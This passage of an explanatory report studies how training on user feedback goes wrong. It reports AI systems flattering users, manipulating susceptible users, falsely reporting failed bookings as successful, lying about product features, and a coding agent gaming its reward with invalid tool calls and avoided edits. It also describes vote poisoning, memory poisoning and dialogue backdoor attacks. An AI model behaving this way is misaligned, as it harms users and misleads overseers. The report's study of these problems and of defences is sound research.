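If a model goes from choosing equally between two harmless phrasings, such as "film" and "movie", to a 60–40 split, the divergence is 0.020. The penalty would be slightly smaller for a near-quadrupling of farewells than for this shift. A heavier penalty would also hold back useful changes. Han and colleagues limited the hacking by trying several penalty weights and reading the responses.

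### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's April 2025 update made its model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger, urge them to act on impulse and reinforce negative emotions. OpenAI says this behaviour raised safety concerns, including about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. It believes that the new reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with the update's other changes, weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, meaning flattery or agreement that the facts don't justify.

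An added reward can have this effect even if the old one still works perfectly. Suppose the primary reward scores a frank answer 2 points above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering answer 3 points ahead. In a weighted average, the flattering answer scores higher once the ratings have more than 40% of the weight.

It is unknown how much the ratings contributed to the failure. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish separate results for each change.

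### Why the release checks missed it

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Its automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release focused on direct harm by malicious users. A small group of users tried the model in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users had responded positively.

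The A/B test was a poor check on this fault. OpenAI's live tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among their measures, and the update had trained the model to earn good ratings, so a model that had learned to flatter people would tend to pass. Meta's heart score would have the same weakness if the company used it both to train a model and to approve it.

Before rolling the update back, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to testers' impressions, and let some users try new versions early. Behaviour problems can now block a release even when A/B results are good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. These changes address the right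 weaknesses, but neither statement includes results showing how well they work.

### How much of the flattery comes from feedback

Many researchers have blamed sycophancy on training with human preferences. Two studies from late 2026 suggest that this is only part of the cause.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three datasets in which people chose between responses. They counted how often the preferred response agreed with the user more than the alternative did, and subtracted how often it agreed less. The differences were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and they were often largest where the user was right.

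The exception was in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses in an open comparison of models. When the user had made an invalid moral claim, the margin there was 23.4 points, compared with −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. The collections also contain different conversations, so the voters may not explain the whole gap. Still, the Chatbot Arena votes, which are the closest to live thumbs-up feedback, showed the strongest preference for undeserved agreement.

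*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models. Across nine comparisons, preference training raised it four times, lowered it four times and left it unchanged once. Before preference training, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it. Removing user feedback would therefore leave most of the sycophancy in place. But the study covers ordinary preference training, so it is weaker evidence about a reward built from feedback by a service's own users, such as the one OpenAI added.

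Flattery can also increase without any change to a model's weights. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of the user directly before a request, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. Recommenders that keep written profiles could show the same effect.

### Learning which users can be swayed

In an early experiment on training LLMs with user feedback, Williams, Carroll and colleagues built four settings in which a simulated user might approve of a harmful response (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024).

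| Setting | What tended to earn approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish | Encourage the user to act on it |
| Booking | Appearing to complete a booking that had failed out of sight | Report false success, or discourage the booking |
| Advice on a risky act | The pleasure that followed if the user went ahead | Play down the dangers |
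| Politics | Agreement | Endorse extreme views |

The model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. In each round, it talked with users simulated by a language model, which rated its responses from 1 to 10. The program treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. It then trained the model on them using a method related to DPO that doesn't need pairs of responses, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

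In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues also tested a case where only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users such encouragement and gave the others proper advice.

A simple calculation shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose encouragement gains $g$ points with a susceptible user and loses $l$ points with anyone else. Encouraging everybody raises the average score only if $0.02g > 0.98l$, so the gain would have to be more than 49 times the loss. Encouraging only the susceptible users raises it whenever $g$ is above zero. Any cue that separates the two groups therefore lets the system avoid the losses with the other 98%.

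In the main experiment, the cue was a profile that described the user as gullible or dependent. The model also learned to use an arbitrary cue, colour preference, when half the users were susceptible and differed from the rest only in preferring red to blue. When the opening messages did not differ, it had to identify susceptible users during the conversation. In that case, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

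### Fixes that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing examples of safe behaviour into each round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour fell only a little. The model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity improved, so the fix made it look safer than it was. Those tests were poor at detecting the problem anyway, since the trained model scored no worse than the original when 2% of users were susceptible.

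They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, though none of the four versions of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the trip. GPT-4o-mini could see the failed booking and had been told that hiding an error was deceptive, but it still missed many of these conversations. Filtering out the obvious ways of earning undeserved approval can therefore lead training to favour ways that the filter doesn't recognise.

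All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues chose situations in which harmful behavior would earn approval. Their booking tool always failed, and they concede that the rewards for risky acts were unrealistic. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of targeting can develop, but not of how often it would happen in a real service.

### What real users approve of

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for cases where it might distort a user's beliefs, make value judgments on the user's behalf, or take over personal decisions. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

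They then examined over 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The ratings depended on what users noticed. Approval was also above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted on Claude's words or judgments and often regretted it.

These ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful response. They are evidence that what users approve of in real use can differ from what benefits them, but they are not evidence that training on the ratings caused the behaviour.

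Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses would correct the problem. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite risky answers and used the reward model to select the best of up to 32 answers to each. This did not change the rate of risky answers much. A general reward for good behaviour can't be relied on to offset users' approval of risky answers if it doesn't penalise them.

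### Avoiding bad reactions at Cursor

A system can also raise its reward by avoiding situations that prompt complaints. Jackson and colleagues (2026) describe two ways Cursor's coding agent learned to do this while being trained on users' live reactions.

The agent uses tools to read files and run commands. The training program originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so the agent could avoid a penalty on a task it would probably fail by making an invalid call. It learned to do this, and Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

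The other method was harder to distinguish from good behaviour. Part of the reward came from the agent's edits to users' code, and the agent received no penalty for code it didn't write. So it avoided risky edits by asking clarifying questions, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor changed the reward.

Suppose a successful attempt earns 1 point, a failed one loses 1, and avoiding the task earns 0. If the chance of success is $p$, an attempt has an expected reward of $2p - 1$, so avoidance scores higher on average whenever $p$ is below 50%. Deducting 1 point for a broken call removes this advantage. The penalty for asking a question must be set more carefully, because some requests are ambiguous. In the earlier film example, the 1-point penalty per question discourages stalling, but a question can still be worthwhile if it improves the next suggestion.

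Meta's heart reward halved the number of follow-up questions, while Cursor's edit reward led to too many. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of quality unless someone also checks whether the answers improved what followed.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed in live training, because people trying to get work done will object, and each hack becomes "a bug report". That is plausible for a broken tool call but much less so for flattery, since the people who tried OpenAI's update before its release seemed to like it.

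Cursor can also measure whether an edit stays in the user's code, and a charming message does little to keep a bad edit there. But an agent can also improve this measure by avoiding hard edits. In a hypothetical example, an agent attempts 60 easy edits, of which 90% last, and 40 hard ones, of which 50% last, so 74 of the 100 edits last. If it skips the hard ones, the success rate rises from 74% to 90%, but only 54 edits last. Cursor's reported 2.28% improvement in lasting edits would be more informative alongside the number of edits attempted.

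### Waiting for the outcome

A rating at the end of a conversation partly reflects what the user expects to happen next, and the system's words can raise that expectation. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) collected the rating after the outcome to try to remove the system's incentive to raise expectations.

In their main test, the system acted as a shop assistant. A simulated shopper asked about three products whose features only the assistant could see, then bought one or left. In ordinary training, the shopper rated the assistant immediately. In the alternative, the shopper gave the rating after a language model had simulated the result of the purchase, such as the shopper discovering that a television lacked the required 8K resolution. The assistant's claims about the television could not change this result.

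When the assistant was trained on immediate ratings, the shopper's satisfaction rose while the real value of the purchases fell. One trained assistant told a shopper that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Simulations of restaurant recommendations and course advice also produced higher immediate ratings and worse choices.

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of the shop assistant with 200 people. They scored each decision from −1 for an unsuitable product to 1 for the cheapest suitable one, with 0 for buying nothing.

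| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally until they learned what they had bought. An A/B test based on immediate ratings would have shown no real difference between them, even though one led people to much worse decisions.

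Liang and colleagues tested the method under favourable conditions. They gave participants requirements that were easy to check, such as a television with 8K resolution, and prepared the assistant's answers in advance. Whether a film will suit someone's evening is much harder to simulate, because the simulation would need to know the very tastes the recommender is trying to learn. A live recommender could ask the next day whether the user had enjoyed the film, but it would get fewer answers and learn more slowly.

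Delayed ratings also miss some harm. In the shop study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so they couldn't discover that they had passed over a suitable product. If a recommender talks a user out of a film they would have loved, the user doesn't watch it and so can't rate it.

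## Users who set out to mislead the system

Someone who wants to mislead a system can choose which false reactions to give, when to give them and how many accounts to use. Defences that work against random mistakes, such as allowing for an occasional wrong rating, can therefore fail against a deliberate campaign.

### Four aims

*AlignPoison* (2026) distinguishes untargeted attacks, which lower the quality of all recommendations, from targeted ones, which promote a particular item. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (2022) adds demotion, which pushes an item down the rankings. In conversational agents, attackers can also plant a false claim or reward behaviour the developers have forbidden.

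| Aim | Example | Trace at risk | What is known about scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage the system for everyone | Praising bad suggestions and rejecting good ones | Shared weights | In theory, lying about a small share of suggestions can be enough |
| Promote or bury an item | Rejecting a rival studio's film | Shared weights or rankings | The number of lies needed grows with the amount of honest feedback |
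| Plant a false claim | Upvoting answers that credit a film with an award it never won | Shared weights or shared memory | Hundreds of votes in one experiment, which a single account could supply |
| Reward forbidden behaviour | Thanking a chatbot for an insult | Conversation, profile or shared weights | One account for its own conversation; about 200 votes in a coding experiment |

Lies in a single conversation or private profile mostly affect the liar, but shared memory or shared weights can spread them to other people. *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents that kept misleading feedback in memory while answering multiple-choice questions. The feedback made one agent choose the attacker's preferred option 12 percentage points more often on cybersecurity questions. Agents built on GPT models changed comparatively little.

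### What happened to Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for 18- to 24-year-olds in the United States, on Twitter in March 2016. Tay soon began posting racist and sexist remarks, and Microsoft took it offline within about a day. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft attributed this to "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. The company had built filters and tested Tay with varied groups of users, but admitted that it had overlooked this kind of attack.

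People often describe Tay as a model that users retrained in a day. Tay's website encouraged this idea by promising that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Microsoft also wrote that it expected the AI to improve with more interaction.

Neither Microsoft's apology nor its spokesperson's statement establishes that abusive messages changed Tay's weights. The apology did not identify the vulnerability or explain how Tay learned. The spokesperson said that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. The eWeek article also reported that Tay began by parroting people and later produced charged remarks of its own. Parroting requires only the current conversation. The later remarks could have come from the conversation, a store of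 earlier messages or new weights.

Tay is good evidence that a group of users can make a public chatbot misbehave within hours, but weak evidence about training on feedback. Microsoft did not say how many accounts were involved.

### Planting a claim through votes

Hilel, Choshen and colleagues (2025) tested in *LLM Hypnosis* whether a user who can only chat with a model and rate its answers could change what it tells other users. The attacker gets the model to make a false claim some of the time, then rates the answers so that training favours the claim. After training, the model may repeat the claim to people who never saw the attacker's messages.

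The model was Zephyr-7B-beta, which has 7 billion parameters. Hilel and colleagues trained it with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method that learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The main results were as follows:

| What the attacker taught | Attacker's share of the ratings | Test | Poisoned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| An imaginary animal exists | 200 of 2,000 | Choosing between two statements | 5% before, 51% to 65% after |
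| False financial news | 200 of 2,000 | Choosing between two statements | 34% before, 81% after |
| Code that skips a security check | 200 of 2,000 | Writing code | 60% after |
| A false claim | 5,000 of 10,000 | Answering an open question | 16% after |

The attack was much weaker when the model answered in its own words, which is how people normally use a chatbot. Even when the attacker supplied 40% of the 5,000 ratings, the model's open answers about the animal and the news went back to what it had learned before. The code result is more worrying. Hilel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new fact that contradicts its earlier training. Promoting a film that the model already has information about is probably closer to the coding case.

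The results also varied with the training method. With DPO, the poisoned answer appeared in about 11% of choices and 5% of open answers. Hilel and colleagues call these effects comparable to KTO's, but 11% is far below the 51% seen with KTO.

Adding ordinary ratings weakened the attack only slightly. With 1,000 poisoned ratings, the false news won 85% of choices when there were 2,000 ordinary ratings and 73% when there were 10,000. A later version of the paper gives the same 73% for one poisoned rating per 100 ordinary ones, which would mean only 100 poisoned ratings, so the number needed at that scale is uncertain by a factor of ten. The model had also already trained on the dataset that supplied the ordinary ratings, so those ratings probably did little to counteract the attack.

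The experiment had no filter for suspicious accounts. A real service could notice one person rating hundreds of similar answers, though it would have more trouble if the votes came from many accounts. Nobody has established how well the attack would work against a commercial model with its own safeguards.

One defence is to train the model on the assumption that some votes are lies. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes versions of DPO that allow for a limited number of reversed preferences. It also cites a proof that an attacker who injects false preferences may need many of them to mislead training on a fixed dataset. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results above, since changing one answer is a smaller goal than controlling a model's overall behaviour.

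### Fake accounts in recommenders

Suppose a recommender ranks films by the share of users who accept them. One film has 120 acceptances out of 200 suggestions, or 60%, and a competing film has 50%. The competing film's studio would need 41 fake rejections to push the first film below 50%. The studio would need 4,001 if the first film had 12,000 acceptances out of 20,000, but only three if that film were new and had 6 out of 10.

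The best counts from real data come from leaderboards that rank language models by public votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) describes a study in which a few hundred false votes among 1.7 million were enough to change the top rankings on Chatbot Arena. The leading models probably had nearly equal scores, so small changes could reorder them. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) found that the number of manipulations an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes.

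People have used fake accounts to manipulate recommenders for decades. In tests on three datasets, the attack in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021) got chosen items recommended to many more users, even when the attacker had only part of the data and the recommender used a detector based on rating scores. Early fake profiles were often easy to recognise because people built them by formula. Language models can now produce more convincing ones, and *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that detectors with fixed rules often miss them.

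Some attacks work only in certain situations. *AlignPoison* studies fake viewing or buying histories that link a target item to a popular one, so that the recommender suggests the target to people who have just chosen the popular item. Everyone else's recommendations could look normal.

There is much less evidence about conversational systems. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026) reports a related attack that mixed poisoned dialogues into the training data of a system that leads conversations towards a goal. The attack is meant to steer the conversation towards a third party's goal when an honest user's words meet a hidden condition, and to leave other conversations unchanged. But the attacker in this study controls entire dialogue records, including the system's replies, and so has far more influence over the training data than someone who can only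 complain about a film.

### Learning with a corruption budget

Theorists measure an attack by the total amount of false reward, whoever supplied it. In the bandit model that learns a user's tastes from accepted and rejected items, the reaction at step $t$ becomes

$$r_t = x_t \cdot \theta + \text{noise} + c_t$$

where $c_t$ is the attacker's change to the reward. The *corruption budget* is the sum of these changes, ignoring their signs:

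$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T} |c_t|$$

Changing one acceptance to a rejection, or the reverse, uses 1 unit of the budget, so a budget of 20 allows 20 reversed reactions, whether they come from one account or 20.

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) introduced this model in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, with click fraud and fake reviews in mind. They point out that standard bandits rely heavily on a short early period of exploration, so a few false rejections during it can lead the system to drop the best option and never try it again. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) cites a proof that an attacker can make a standard contextual bandit choose a particular action in nearly every round, with a total amount of tampering that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

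As a remedy, Lykouris and colleagues propose running several learners in parallel at different speeds. If a slow learner receives only one reaction in 100, chosen at random, it also receives about 1% of the lies on average. It takes longer to rule out an option, but once it does, the faster learners must drop that option too, even if they still rate it highly.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, proved that an algorithm that knows the budget can keep its regret to about

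$$d\sqrt{T} + dC$$

for $d$ features and $T$ reactions, leaving out logarithmic factors. The first term is the cost of learning from honest but noisy reactions. The second grows in direct proportion to the budget, and no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

A real service doesn't know the budget of lies, $C$, so the same guarantee holds only while $C$ is below roughly $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of reactions. That is about 100 lies in 10,000 reactions (1%), or about 1,000 in a million (0.1%). Beyond this limit, any algorithm that learns almost as fast as possible from honest users can, in the worst case, keep making bad choices for as long as it runs.

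### Giving uncertain reactions less weight

The algorithm that achieves these results is a small change to the ordinary bandit. It multiplies each reaction's contribution to the estimate by a weight

$$w = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{x^{\top} M^{-1} x}}\right)$$

The square root is the same measure of uncertainty that gives unfamiliar films a bonus, and the designer sets the threshold $\kappa$. Reactions count in full when the kind of item is familiar and count for less when it is unfamiliar.

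Suppose the system knows a lot about a user's taste for light films and nothing about their taste for romantic ones, so that $M$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A false acceptance of a purely light film moves the estimate for lightness by at most 0.01. Without weighting, a false acceptance of a purely romantic film would move the estimate for romance from 0 to 0.5. With $\kappa$ at 0.2, that reaction gets a weight of 0.2, and the estimate rises to only 0.17. The weights limit the influence of each lie, so the total distortion can't exceed $\kappa C$ by the measure used in the proof.

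The weight this method gives a reaction doesn't depend on whether the reaction is surprising, though the method is sometimes described as down-weighting surprising observations. An enthusiastic "yes" and a flat "no" to the same film get the same weight. This matters for people with unusual tastes, whose honest reactions would look surprising. The drawback is that the system learns more slowly about anything new. In the example, the user would have to react to about 40 romantic films before a reaction to another one counted in full.

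### When the user's stated wishes are false

*Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (Cao, Shi and Shroff, 2026) applies similar ideas to a conversational system that learns from ratings and from requests such as "cheap and clean hotel". It turns the requests into a ranking of the user's priorities. An adversary scrambles the priorities behind the ranking in a share $\varepsilon$ of requests.

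The system gives each ranking its own correction term and penalises every correction that isn't zero. An ordinary ranking needs no correction, while one that fits badly with the rest can be explained by its correction instead of changing the estimate of the user's priorities. The regret grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{T \log T} + \sqrt{\varepsilon T}\,\log T$$

so a small share of false requests costs little. As the share rises, the system relies more on ratings. Once about half of the requests are false, no method can reliably recover the user's priorities from them. In tests with 20% of requests corrupted, the system had less regret than the other methods, including the conversational bandit ConUCB.

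Cao and colleagues had misunderstandings by language models in mind, and their results suit that problem better than deliberate fraud. Ratings are honest in their model, but a fraudster would lie in the ratings too. The limit of one half also applies to a single user's requests, but if someone creates an account to lie, all of its requests may be false.

### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is to cap each account's influence. If an attack takes 200 ratings and each account can contribute only five to a training run, the attacker needs 40 accounts. Requiring people to verify their identity makes those accounts harder to obtain. But a cap also limits sincere users who complain often, and identity checks may discourage people from giving feedback at all.

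A service can also wait until several independent users agree before it changes the shared model. If it required the same complaint from at least three of five randomly chosen users, attackers with 10% of the accounts would succeed less than 1% of the time. But a sincere complaint shared by 10% of users would pass just as rarely. The rule also fails if the accounts only appear to be independent.

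Training can't corrupt a fixed judge, like the separate reader in Kongsilp's experiments, but a judge that sees only what users write will accept a convincing lie. A judge that can consult a film catalogue could reject a claim about an invented award, though it couldn't tell whether someone enjoyed the film. Operators also have to update the judge by hand.

Tests before release catch some attacks, but general tests of ability are not enough. In experiments by Hilel and colleagues, the model's score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, barely changed after poisoning. A more useful test would compare the old and new models on questions whose answers could benefit somebody, such as which studio's films to recommend. Such tests could still miss an attack that depends on a hidden condition, and they delay each update.

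If a bad update gets through, the operator can restore the earlier weights, but the system loses whatever it has learned from honest users since. Rollback doesn't remove the false votes from the training data, so the next training run could reproduce the fault. The operator therefore needs a record of which account supplied each example. The faulty version also has to stay offline. Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter five days after apologising, and it posted about drugs, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

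### How filters silence unusual users

*Online Corrupted User Detection and Regret Minimization* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes another defence, which groups users with similar tastes and flags anyone whose reactions differ too much from their group's. In a simulation, 100 of 1,000 users reversed their reactions during the first 20,000 of a million rounds.

The detector's score was the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen malicious user as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing would score 0.5. After 200,000 rounds, long after the attack had ended, the score was 0.60. It reached 0.86 after a million rounds, or about 1,000 reactions per user. Few conversational recommenders would collect that many reactions from each person. With data from Yelp, where some users had been labelled as fraudulent, the final score was 0.63.

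Wang and colleagues prove that, once the groups are accurate, the users their method flags are very likely to be malicious. But the proof assumes that every honest user has exactly the same tastes as the rest of their group, so a sincere person who fits no group can look like a fraudster. The same problem affects one of their tests, which counted Amazon reviewers as malicious if under 20% of the votes on their reviews were "helpful". A deaf reviewer who complains about missing captions might get few "helpful" votes from people who don't need captions.

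A filter can look accurate on average while silencing such a group. Imagine a film service with 10,000 users:

| Users | Number | Flagged as suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 90 |
| Deaf users who reject films without captions | 200 | 120 |
| Everyone else | 9,700 | 97 |

The filter catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags only 2.2% of honest users. But it ignores 60% of deaf users, whose complaints resemble a coordinated campaign because many of them object to the same films for the same reason.

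Researchers have measured this effect in federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model by sending in updates. *FUSE* (2026) studied honest participants whom the shared model served worst. A common filter based on update size rejected 22% to 36% of their updates, and up to 92% under one attack, while catching 61% to 69% of the malicious ones. The paper's own method rejected at most 10% of these honest updates and caught at least 86% of the malicious ones, so better filters can reduce the harm. These filters rely on a similar assumption, although they screen model updates rather than complaints. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) found that standard ways of limiting the effect of false reports, such as taking the median, broke down as honest participants' data became more varied.

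A recommender can act on an unusual complaint for the user who made it, even when there is too little evidence to change the shared model. If a user says that a film has no captions, the system can immediately stop suggesting films without captions to that person. A false complaint would then affect only the account that made it. But every deaf user would have to make the same complaint separately. The service can avoid this by checking the film for captions after a single complaint, since the result doesn't depend on how many people agree.
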